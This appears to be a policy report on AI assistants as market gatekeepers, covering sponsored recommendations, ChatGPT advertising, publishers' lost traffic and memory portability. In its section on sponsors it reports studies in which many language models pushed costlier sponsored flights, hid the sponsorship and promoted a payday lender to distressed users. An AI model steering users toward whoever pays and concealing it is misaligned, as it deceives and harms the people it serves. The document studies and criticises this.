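Sometimes one company builds an assistant and another sells it. The Act designates the company that provides a service to users, and its list of services doesn't include supplying the underlying model as a separate item. For Siri, that company is Apple, although Google helped to build the models. Someone who reaches ChatGPT through Siri might count as a user of both services.

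Suppose instead that five European phone companies each sell an assistant under their own name, all running on OpenAI's model and each with 20 million users. OpenAI's model would serve 100 million people, but no brand would reach 45 million. The Act forbids a company to split up its own service to stay below the thresholds, but these would be independent businesses with their own customers. The Commission could look at who controls the service. If the phone companies choose which shops and apps their assistants recommend, there are five separate gateways and OpenAI is a supplier. If OpenAI makes those choices and the phone companies add only a name and a logo, the case for treating OpenAI as the gatekeeper is much stronger.

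## Whose interests the assistant serves when it recommends

A company that decides which shops its assistant recommends can choose them to benefit its users or itself. Suppose somebody asks for a kettle, and the assistant suggests one for $60 when an equally good one costs $40. The user can't tell from the suggestion alone whether the company earns a commission on the $60 kettle, the assistant missed the cheaper one, or it picked the color the user usually buys.

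### Steering, error and personalization

Steering means moving a user towards an option that serves someone else better than it serves the user. Self-preferencing is steering by a firm towards its own products. Judge Mehta declined to forbid it in the Google case. A shop's AI assistant is self-preferencing if it recommends the shop's own brand of kettle over a better one, but not if the shop's kettle is the best one for that user.

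Steering and honest mistakes both leave the user with a worse product, but only steering consistently favors whoever pays. Personalization changes the recommendation because people want different things, so a student and a hotel owner might get different kettles. A researcher can distinguish steering from both by changing which seller pays while keeping the user, the request and the products the same. The assistant is steering if its recommendation shifts toward whichever seller pays.

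Some cases are less clear. An assistant might learn that a particular user never compares prices and start showing that person more expensive products. This uses personal information but doesn't benefit the user, so it is steering. An error also stops being honest if the company discovers it and leaves it uncorrected because it makes money.

### When a commission changes the recommendation

A small model shows how much a commission has to matter before it changes what the assistant recommends. Suppose the assistant gives each product a score and recommends the one with the highest:

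score = value to the user + *w* × commission

The weight *w* is how much the assistant counts a dollar of commission relative to a dollar of value to the user. Product A is worth $10 to the user and pays no commission. Product B is worth $9 to the user and pays a $3 commission.

| Weight on commission | Score of A | Score of B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | A |
| 0.2 | 10 | 9.6 | A |
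| 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | B |

The choice flips when 9 + 3*w* exceeds 10, which means *w* must be more than one third. In general, the weight has to exceed the difference in value divided by the difference in commission. If B were worth 9.9, a weight of just over one thirtieth would be enough. Steering is therefore easiest between products of nearly equal value, where each user loses little and is unlikely to notice. The company can still earn a lot if this happens millions of times. B's seller can also lower the threshold by paying more. A commission of 6 would reduce it to one sixth.

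Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, fitted a more detailed version of this model to the behavior of real language models. Each language model recommended flights for a booking company that earned commission on some of them. The researchers varied the commission from 1 to 20 percent and the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000, since an expensive ticket hurts a poor customer more. Most language models took the cost to the customer into account, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission. Many already favored the sponsored flight, so a larger commission could change little. The simple model may therefore describe a company's incentives better than it describes how a language model chooses.

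### Why one recommendation is hard to check

A page of search results shows several options, so a user can compare prices, skip the results marked as ads, or scroll down. If an assistant gives a single recommendation, the user would have to repeat the search to find out what it left out, which is the work they wanted to avoid by asking. The assistant also writes the explanation for its own recommendation.

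Outsiders also struggle to tell whose interests a recommendation serves. A researcher can save a page of search results and compare it with what other people see. But an assistant's answer may depend on a long conversation and on what it has stored about the user, so two people who are recommended different kettles cannot easily tell why. An agent that buys without asking may leave only a receipt. A proper audit would need the company's instructions to the model and its records of what the model considered, and companies rarely publish either.

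### How agents choose when nobody pays them

Shopping agents have strong biases even when they earn no commission. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They asked three models to choose something suitable for a typical person, in categories from toothpaste to washing machines. For each category they created 500 versions of the page, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels, which let them measure the effect of each change.

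All three models favored the top row but differed in which columns they favored. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5 percent of the time in the bottom right corner, it chose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. A "Sponsored" label cut a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to between 7.9 and 8.9 percent, depending on the model. An "Overall Pick" label, which is the shop's own endorsement, raised it to between 19.9 and 42.6 percent. A shop could therefore steer other companies' agents by putting this label on its own-brand products.

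Sellers can influence the agents too. The researchers had another model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. In a quarter of the tests, this significantly changed the product's market share, in one case by 23.6 percentage points. The experiment left out much of real shopping, including pages with details about each product, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. An update to one model during the study shifted its preference from products in the bottom row to those in the top row, so a seller can lose customers even if no one has changed the product or paid for a better position.

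Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied a market in which both customers and businesses used agents. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses to order Mexican food or hire contractors. Each customer needed particular items and features, such as parking, at the lowest price. When the researchers gave the customers' agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the lists of results were longer. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 percent for GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

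The agents also accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 percent of cases, which gave fast businesses an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slow ones. Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to mistakes, since these agents had instructions to serve only the customer. Yet a company that ran such a market could profit from the mistake by delivering its paying partners' offers a second early. This would steer customers toward those partners even if the agents still followed their instructions.

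### What models do when they have a sponsor

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues tested what happens when the company that runs the assistant has sponsors. They instructed each model to favor certain airlines but did not require it to. When a customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or one that cost little more than half as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent.

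On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight to 64 percent of customers who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor. Rich customers did not get a better flight for the higher fare, although the pattern looks like personalization and a high fare does hurt them less.

In another test, the customer asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. The models often brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. When they did, they gave no false facts about either flight, but on average they failed to make the sponsorship clear 65 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus rarely or never described the sponsored flight more favorably, depending on the version of the test, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship, which the customer would want to know about.

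In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments with ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials, and the OpenAI models did so in 53 percent. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1 percent for the open models and zero for the OpenAI models. The table shows the user both prices, which restores some of what a page of results provides.

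This remedy works only if users know to ask for the table, and an agent that buys on its own may never show them one. It also does not address products that are bad for the user. In all 200 trials in which a user in financial distress asked for help, the two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender, which makes short-term loans at very high interest.

The exact percentages call for some caution because Maier and colleagues found three technical mistakes that a careful researcher could easily make, each of which changed a result by tens of percentage points. In both studies, the researchers also told the models about the sponsors, so the results show how readily a model follows a company's hint but are not evidence that any company gives its assistant such hints.

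### What people notice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured the effect on people. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. They later asked participants which books the system had promoted. The last column gives the average share of correct answers, counting people who noticed no promotion as zero.

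| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

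Putting sponsored books first had hardly any effect in either a chatbot or a search engine. What the chatbot wrote had a large effect. Labels did not reliably reduce this effect, since the drop from 61.2 to 55.5 percent could be due to chance. Trying to hide the persuasion made it weaker but also much harder to detect.

The participants may not have lost much. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the others, and people who had used a persuasive chatbot were about as willing as anyone else to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share of them who kept it was about 5 percentage points lower. Talking someone into a flight that costs twice as much may be harder, because prices are easier to compare than novels. Still, these results suggest that a company can influence people's choices more through what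 the assistant says than through an ad placed beside its words.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

In December 2024, OpenAI still saw its independence from advertising as an advantage. It had also described ads as a "last resort", according to Storyboard18. By December 2, 2025, it was preparing to introduce them, but that day it postponed the project so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. It announced the ads in January 2026 and began showing them in the United States on February 9.

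OpenAI shows ads in ChatGPT to adults on the free plan and on Go, a subscription that cost $8 a month in the United States when OpenAI announced the ads. At first, the ads were labeled and appeared below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company chooses ads by the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads that person has responded to before. Somebody asking for recipes might see an ad for a grocery delivery service. Advertisers do not see the chats and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI said it would not show ads near topics such as health or politics. People on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

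Advertisers compete in an auction that considers both bids and relevance, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). In a simple version, each bid is multiplied by its relevance, so a $2 bid with a relevance of 0.9 scores 1.8 and beats a $3 bid with a relevance of 0.5, which scores 1.5. The winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up, here about $1.67. A language model infers what the user wants over several messages and runs the auction, Osmundson reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). The conversation therefore influences the ads, though OpenAI promises there is no influence in the other direction.

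OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) calls this promise "answer independence" and says that answers depend on what is most helpful to the user. If OpenAI keeps the promise, its ads are more like the placement in the book experiment, which had little effect, than like the persuasion.

The evidence that it keeps the promise comes from OpenAI itself. In March 2026 the company reported that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust. But most people in the book experiment did not notice that a chatbot was steering them, so users' trust is a poor test of whether an assistant is trustworthy. No independent audit appears to have tested the promise. Researchers could ask ChatGPT the same questions before and after a brand starts to advertise and check whether it recommends the brand more often. They would need many brands that started on different dates,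 because OpenAI's model updates could also change the recommendations.

OpenAI has reasons to keep its word, because its subscriptions depend on people trusting the answers. Its advertising income was also still small in August 2026, when it reached a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is at most a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's weekly users, and Google's search business earned sixty times the $1 billion in a single quarter. But the incentive for OpenAI to break its word is growing. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. OpenAI has also introduced picture ads, some of which appear while ChatGPT is making an image, according to its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

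The promise also covers only the ads that OpenAI sells. *Ads for Agents*, a paper from November 2026, examines ad-serving MCP servers, tools that deliver advertising to an agent along with the information it requested. A user may never see such an ad, but it could still affect the agent's answer.

### Advertising in other assistants

Google began showing ads in AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and had extended them to eleven more countries by December. Its search business already depends on ads, so it had no earlier promise to break. Google does not disclose Universal Cart's ranking method, so outsiders cannot tell whether payment affects the ranking.

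| Assistant | How the company uses advertising |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labeled ads, kept separate from the answer, on the free and Go plans |
| Google's AI Overviews | Ads with the AI-written search results |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads in Copilot Search and Copilot Answers |
| Meta AI | Conversations help to choose ads on Meta's other services |
| Claude | No ads, and no unrequested product placements |

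No company has publicly described an auction for inserting sponsored content into the text of an answer, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. Inserting such content is already technically feasible. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalized ads into its replies, and its scores on some standard tests fell by only about 2 percent.

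In the United States, a company could break the law if its assistant recommended a sponsored flight without mentioning the sponsorship. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, considers an ad deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is independent or impartial. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) quotes this 2015 policy. Wu and colleagues point out that the FTC also considers a ranking deceptive if it looks objective but secretly depends on payment.

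Both rules predate shopping agents, and both rely on disclosure. But in the book experiment, more than half of the people who saw "Sponsored" labels still followed the chatbot's advice, so a label may satisfy the law but do little to protect the user. It is also unclear where an agent that buys by itself should put the label. A label on the receipt comes too late, so the agent would have to disclose any commission when it asks for approval or when the user first sets it up.

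### An assistant with a duty of loyalty

A stronger rule would require the assistant to put its user first. Lawyers owe their clients this kind of loyalty, and a lawyer who secretly took money from the other side would breach that duty. In the commission model, a loyal assistant gives zero weight to commission.

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish a representative, who acts for one party, from a go-between, who deals with both and may serve neither. They expect most assistants to become "platform agents", go-betweens that follow the business interests of the company that controls them. They want people to have "agent advocates" instead, which would act only for the user and run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. An advocate could compare shops without reporting the user's habits to any of them, and make it easier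 for the user to leave a service that treated them badly.

A company could build an advocate on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but Kapoor and colleagues consider this too fragile because the supplier might change its strategy. OpenAI's reversal on advertising shows that this can happen quickly. The researchers therefore call for publicly supported models and computing power that no platform controls. They also want regulators to stop platforms from blocking users' agents, and propose credentials that could certify an agent's duty to its user.

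Cost is the most immediate objection. Ads help pay for free access to ChatGPT, and without them some people might have to use a weaker assistant or none. Kapoor and colleagues accept that, for some time, capable advocates will need more computing power than a phone or laptop can provide, so somebody has to pay for servers. Public funding is one answer, but it would have to continue as long as people used the service.

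A cheaper compromise would be to charge every seller the same commission. In the commission model, A would then score 10 + 3*w* and B would score 9 + 3*w*, so A would win whatever the weight. The company could earn money from sales without having a reason to prefer one product over another. It would still have a reason to recommend buying something when the user needed nothing, and to ignore shops that refused to pay. A duty of loyalty could allow equal commissions and address these two problems separately.

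The duty is harder to enforce because, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a language model is loyal. The shopping experiments also show that an agent can favor a seller simply because of its place on the page. A regulator who punished every bad recommendation would therefore punish honest errors too. Applying the duty to what the company does would be more practical. This would cover the instructions it writes, the payments it accepts and the goals it sets in training, for example. Regulators could demand records of these and then run tests that change only who pays. This would catch deliberate steering more easily than a bias the company had failed to look for.

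People may also prefer a convenient platform agent to a loyal but less capable one. Kapoor and colleagues reply that there are many positions between platform agents and advocates, and that any safe move towards advocates would help. An ad-free subscription is one such move, although a company can stop selling ads and still profit from its recommendations in other ways.

Loyalty to one user can also conflict with loyalty to another. If two people ask the same company's assistant for the last table at a restaurant, it cannot get the table for both. A fair rule, such as serving whoever asked first, may be enough there, but not when one user is selling a car to the other, because the seller wants the highest price and the buyer wants the lowest. A law firm would normally turn one of them away, but a company with a billion users can hardly do that. It could give each person a separate agent and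 keep their information apart, so that the buyer's agent never learned the lowest price the seller would take. Each user would then have to trust the company to maintain that separation, even when a quick sale would earn it a commission.

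## What websites lose when the assistant answers in their place

An assistant can be completely loyal to its user and still harm the websites it relies on. If someone asks how long to boil an egg and the assistant repeats a time it found on a cooking site, the user is satisfied but the site gets no visitor.

### Content in exchange for visits

Most websites let search engines copy their pages for free, usually without a contract. In return, search engines send them readers, and the sites earn money by showing those readers ads or selling them subscriptions and products. A site can tell a search engine not to crawl it, but people will then have trouble finding it through search.

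AI answers draw on the same copied pages as search results but give people less reason to visit them. A reader with a list of links has to open one to learn how long to boil an egg, but an AI answer includes the time, so its links are mainly useful for checking it. Some publishers argue that they agreed to crawling only so that search engines could display and link to their work, according to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

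### How many clicks disappear

The most detailed public measurement is the Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew tracked the browsing of 900 consenting American adults in March 2025, then repeated their 68,879 different Google searches and found that 18 percent produced an AI summary.

People clicked an ordinary search result on 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary and 8 percent of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source cited in the summary only 1 percent of the time. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

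If the summaries caused the whole difference, they removed 6 of the original 15 clicks per 100 searches in which they appeared, or 40 percent. Only 18 percent of searches had a summary, so the loss across all searches was then about 1.1 clicks per 100 (0.18 × 6), or 7 percent of the original 15. If half of all searches produced a summary, the same calculation would give a loss of 20 percent.

But Pew did not run an experiment, and the searches that produced a summary differed from those that didn't. Only 8 percent of searches with one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53 percent of those with ten words or more. A person who types a newspaper's name wants to open its website, while a person who asks how many ounces are in a pound might not have clicked anything even without a summary. This difference probably makes the effect of the summaries look larger than it was. Pew also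 repeated the searches in April, when Google may have shown summaries for different ones, and such mismatches would make the effect look smaller.

Google has long denied that AI Overviews take clicks away from websites, as Thubron notes in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. The company also says that total clicks are fairly stable and that their quality has improved. Additional searches could make up for some of the lost clicks, and Mehta found that Americans' use of Google Search had risen by 1.5 to 2 percent since AI Overviews appeared. On Pew's numbers, though, that increase would replace at most about a quarter of the lost clicks. A stable total could also hide large losses at some sites, since Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit alone supplied 15 percent of the sources cited in the summaries.

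It is plausible that people who click through after reading a summary are more valuable visitors, because they probably want to know more. Whether this makes up for the lost visitors depends on how the site earns money. If 2 of every 100 visitors to a magazine used to subscribe, and only 60 visitors now come for every 100 who came before, the magazine gains as many subscribers as before if about 3.3 percent of the remaining visitors subscribe. A site paid for each ad it shows gains much less from having keener readers.

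Publishers have had trouble checking this claim. The CMA found that Google gave them too little information to judge the value of clicks from AI answers. It now requires Google to label these visits so that publishers can see for themselves how long visitors stay and whether they subscribe.

### Why a site cannot easily refuse

Google uses one main crawler, Googlebot, for both ordinary search results and AI answers. A newspaper that blocks Googlebot to stay out of AI Overviews also risks disappearing from Google Search, which few newspapers can do without.

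Google's Google-Extended setting lets a site withhold its pages from the training of Google's general models and from answers in the Gemini app. It did not cover AI Overviews or the fine-tuning (further training for a particular job) of models used in Search. The UK requirement, which the CMA imposed on June 3, 2026, covers both.

| Google's use of a page | What a site could refuse before | What the UK requirement adds |
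|---|---|---|
| Training general models | Yes, through Google-Extended | Clearer information about the setting |
| Answers in the Gemini app | Yes, through Google-Extended | Clearer information about the setting |
| Fine-tuning AI models for Search | No | A right to refuse, but only for pages not yet used |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode | Only by leaving Search | A right to refuse for a site, a section or a single page |

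Some publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. They could then block the AI crawler themselves and check their own records for visits from it. A trade association pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI already do this. Google called the idea an extreme remedy. The CMA rejected it because Google would have to copy much of the web twice, and even a small cost for each site would add up to a large one. Under the CMA's approach, publishers have to rely on Google to respect their settings and on the CMA to make sure it does.

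### The American courts reject the publishers' claims

The US government asked for a similar right to refuse in its search case against Google. Its proposal would have let publishers allow Google to index their pages for search but block their use in any AI product they chose. Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the proposal in September 2025 (*United States of America et al. v. Google LLC*, 2025). He accepted that publishers were "caught between a rock and a hard place", but he had heard no testimony from any of them. He also thought the proposal did not fit the violation, because Google had broken the law through its default contracts, not its treatment of websites.

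Chegg, an education company, also sued Google in 2025, and Penske Media, the publisher of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued later. They argued that Google had used its power in search to obtain their content for AI products without paying. Mehta, who also heard these suits, dismissed them on September 30, 2026, writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (quoted in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). According to *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026), he found that the companies had described an "expectation" on Google's part, not an agreement. Another federal court had dismissed a similar suit earlier that year.

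Publishers therefore have a weaker case under American competition law because their old exchange with Google was informal. Google sent them readers for many years in return for their pages, but they have no contract to enforce now that it sends fewer. These rulings do not settle the separate question of whether using the pages in AI answers infringes copyright.

### What the UK requirement changes

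The CMA could act without proving that Google had broken the law, because it had already given Google strategic market status in search. Google must let sites refuse the uses in the table, and it may not rank a site lower for refusing. It may not get around a refusal by paying another company to copy the pages, although it can still use open-source collections of web data that contain them. When it uses a page in an AI answer, it must take reasonable steps to name the source clearly and give readers a way to reach it. It must also tell publishers how often their pages appear in AI answers and how often people click on them.

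The CMA left the Gemini assistant out of Google's designation, but the requirement still applies to Gemini because it covers anything Google collects for search and then uses in its other AI services. The requirement does not apply to ChatGPT, and Google complained that it could therefore face heavier restrictions than its closest AI rivals. The CMA replied that it was addressing problems that come from Google's position in search, which its rivals do not share.

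Google also objected to letting sites keep single pages out of AI answers, saying it would have to crawl the web constantly to keep up. The CMA saw no evidence of this and kept the rule. A newspaper can therefore withhold a year-long investigation but leave its train timetables and opening hours available.

The right covers publishers everywhere, but only for answers that Google shows to people in the UK. That limits its value to a newspaper such as the *Guardian*, which earns 38 percent of its revenue abroad. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has said it will offer the controls worldwide. Google has until early March 2027 to finish them in the UK, and the CMA expects important parts well before then.

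Many publishers may not dare to refuse Google the use of their pages in AI answers. If one of ten recipe sites withdraws, Google can answer from the other nine. The site that withdrew loses its links in the AI answer, and most people will still read the answer and leave. All ten might do better by refusing together, but each has a reason to stay in. A newspaper with an exclusive story is in a stronger position, because Google cannot get the facts elsewhere until other newspapers report them.

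Several publishers therefore wanted the CMA to set fair terms of payment at once. In January 2026 the CMA planned to wait 12 months to see how its first measures worked (CMA, *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK*, 2026). By June, after Google had announced that it would build more AI into Search, the CMA said it would start work on payment terms earlier if necessary. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) objected more broadly that the CMA's proposals for search left the causes of Google's market power untouched. Better settings make it easier to refuse Google, but a publisher that depends on Google for readers still has little bargaining power when it asks for money.

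### The European investigation

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in 2025 into Google's use of publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode. It was concerned that publishers had no way to keep their pages out of these features. The investigation also covers Google's use of YouTube creators' videos to train AI, as CBINEWS reports in *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026).

Google's new controls may address part of this concern. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about the controls in August 2026. If publishers reply that they can opt out in theory but not in practice, the Commission will have a reason to ask for more than an opt-out setting.

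French publishers want payment as well as control. In August, a press association asked France's competition authority to make Google pay for the material in AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay for its AI answers*). In October, five other French groups complained to the European Commission and submitted evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on July 22 (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). Because the launch came late in France, researchers can compare French sites before and after that date with sites in countries where nothing changed, which could give better evidence than Pew's. The Commission's investigation was still open at the end of October, and Google could face a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

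### Whether assistants will run short of new material

A language model cannot report from a flooded town or test a pair of shoes by wearing them for a month. Assistants depend on people to do this work and publish the results. If answers replace visits, websites earn less and can pay for less reporting and testing, and the assistants' answers eventually get worse.

The early steps of this argument have the strongest evidence. AI summaries very probably reduce clicks, and a site that relies on ads or subscriptions earns less with fewer readers. How far sites will cut back and how soon users would notice are much less certain. The CMA thought that protecting publishers' incentives to create good material could bring very large benefits, but it could not quantify them precisely. Google said the CMA's estimates were too high, partly because they overstated how much of news sites' traffic comes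 from its search engine.

Some sites lose little or even gain. A shop earns money from sales, not readers, so it benefits if an assistant sends it fewer visitors who are more ready to buy, as Walmart reports. A tax office wants people to know the filing deadline, whether they learn it from its site or from an assistant. Government sites made up 6 percent of the sources in the AI summaries that Pew examined, compared with 2 percent in ordinary results. News sites made up 5 percent of both, so Google's summaries do not leave them out, but hardly anyone clicks the citations, so they bring in little money to pay reporters.

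The losses fall mainly on independent sites that depend on readers, such as newspapers, recipe sites and product reviewers. This matters particularly for shopping assistants, which will have to rely more on what sellers write if reviewers close and shops do not. Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting a seller's description can change which product an agent picks.

Licensing deals could replace some of the lost income. Google gave the US court examples of publishers that had signed content agreements with both Google and its competitors, and an economist who testified for Google said that "everybody's working with everybody else". But the owner of a small cooking site will probably never get to negotiate with Google the way a large newspaper group can. Licensing could also strengthen the largest AI companies. Turley testified that Google could pay much more than OpenAI and obtain "most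 favored nation" terms, which promise that no other buyer will get a better deal. Google's economist replied that such terms are common and can help competition.

Paid crawling could work for smaller sites because it needs no negotiation. The site blocks an AI company's crawler unless the company pays a set price for each page. Suppose a recipe site loses 4,000 visits a month to AI answers and each visit was worth two cents, a loss of $80. If AI crawlers read 8,000 of its pages that month, a price of one cent a page would make up for the loss. But a company can copy a page once and use it in a million answers, so the number of copies is a poor measure of lost visits. Payment for each answer would match the loss better, though the site's owner would have to trust the company's count.

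A site can charge a company that uses a separate crawler for AI, because blocking that crawler does not remove the site from search. It could not charge Google in the same way without losing the readers who came from Search. The UK controls make charging Google possible in principle, since a site can now keep its pages out of AI answers, stay in Search and offer to lift the restriction for a fee.

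AI companies have their own reason to pay, because their assistants need new material, but each would prefer that somebody else paid. If OpenAI's money keeps a local newspaper open, Google's assistant can also use the facts the paper reports, unless the paper withholds its pages from Google. Google, for its part, complains that some publishers would let it use their pages in answers, to get the visits, but refuse to let it train the models behind those answers.

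## How users come to depend on one assistant

Users, like websites that need readers from Google, may find it hard to leave an assistant, and they can come to depend on it in four separate ways. Suppose an assistant that someone has used for two years stops working. If they are locked in, they have to rebuild their stored information and connected accounts elsewhere. If they used it out of habit, they open the app the next morning without thinking. If they have lost a skill, they can no longer write a difficult letter alone, and if they relied on the assistant emotionally, they miss it as they would miss a friend.

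Stored data and emotional attachment do not always occur together. An accountant may have two years of files connected to ChatGPT and feel no attachment to it, while a lonely teenager may be deeply attached to a chatbot that stores almost nothing.

### What an assistant remembers

ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved facts, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. When the feature launched in April 2024, it mostly kept facts that users asked it to keep. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a system that reviews many conversations in the background and updates what it has stored. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that the user went there.

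OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a diver who asks what to buy for automatic flash with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT writes a general shopping list and leaves the diver to check which parts fit together. With memory, it names a flash trigger that fits the diver's camera and housing. A rival with an equally good model would look worse to this diver because it had no record of the camera.

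Claude keeps its memory as a list of topics that users can read and edit. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and religion unless the user opts in, and never stores financial account numbers. Gemini can use a person's Gmail, photos and search history, with permission.

### Moving between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

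Switching became easier in 2026. Anthropic opened its memory import to free users on March 2 (MacRumors, *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users*, 2026). Google followed with its own switching tools on March 26. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) acknowledges that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". Google was still promoting its tools in November (Google, *ICYMI*, 2026).

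Both companies transfer memory the same way. The user copies a prompt from the new assistant and pastes it into the old one, which lists what it has stored. The user then pastes that list into the new assistant.

| Assistant | What users can take out | What users can bring in |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Chat history, as a file | Projects, settings and recent chats from three coding and work agents |
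| Gemini | Chat history, as a file | A pasted list of memories; chat history in files of up to 5 GB |
| Claude | Chats and memory, as a file | A pasted list of memories |

The pasted list is only as accurate and complete as the old assistant's answer, and the user can't easily check it. OpenAI warns that its own memory summary leaves things out. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the import is experimental, and Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work, so a nut allergy might be lost.

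Most chatbots let users export their full chat history, and text is easy to move, as Tech Policy Press points out. Permissions are harder to move, because a new assistant has to ask again for access to the user's email, calendar and shop accounts. The user also has to set up any scheduled tasks again.

OpenAI has gone furthest in letting people who use agents at work transfer their data from other tools. Since August 2026, its desktop app has been able to import project folders, project memories, tool settings and the last 30 days of chats from Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Cursor, according to KOCPC. The app can also keep importing later changes, so a programmer could use ChatGPT and Claude side by side without maintaining two sets of notes.

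### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company. This applies to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The copy would clearly include a message in which somebody mentions being vegetarian, but probably not a preference for quiet restaurants that ChatGPT inferred from twenty conversations, because regulators have read the right as excluding a company's own inferences.

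In February 2024, the EU's competition chief was already asking whether people should be able to move an assistant's memories of them between models (Gil and Newman, 2024, *ChatGPT ‘memory’ mode raises data-portability questions from EU’s Vestager*). *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024), from DTI, a group that promotes data transfers, argues that portability should cover what users type and what the model answers, but not inferred data. Leaving out inferred data matters less for assistants than for most services, because a rival's model can make its own inferences from the exported chats.

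The Digital Markets Act goes further, but only for gatekeepers. According to the European Commission, they must give users, and any company a user authorizes, free, continuous, real-time access to the data those users provide or generate. In principle, a German could have Google continuously send her search history to ChatGPT. She has no equivalent right to a continuous feed from ChatGPT, because OpenAI is not a gatekeeper under the Act. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together EU privacy regulators, drafted guidelines with the Commission on how the two laws apply together (EDPB 2025).

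Neither law requires the new assistant to accept the data. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the import tools did not work in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK as of April 2026. Europeans therefore had fewer assistants to move their data to, despite having the stronger right to export it.

### When a switch pays for itself

Suppose a rival assistant would save its user 5 minutes a day but takes 20 hours to set up, including reconnecting accounts and correcting early mistakes. The user breaks even after 240 days (1,200 minutes ÷ 5 minutes a day), or about eight months. If an import tool cuts the setup to two hours, the user breaks even after 24 days. If the rival saves only one minute a day and setup still takes 20 hours, breaking even takes more than three years.

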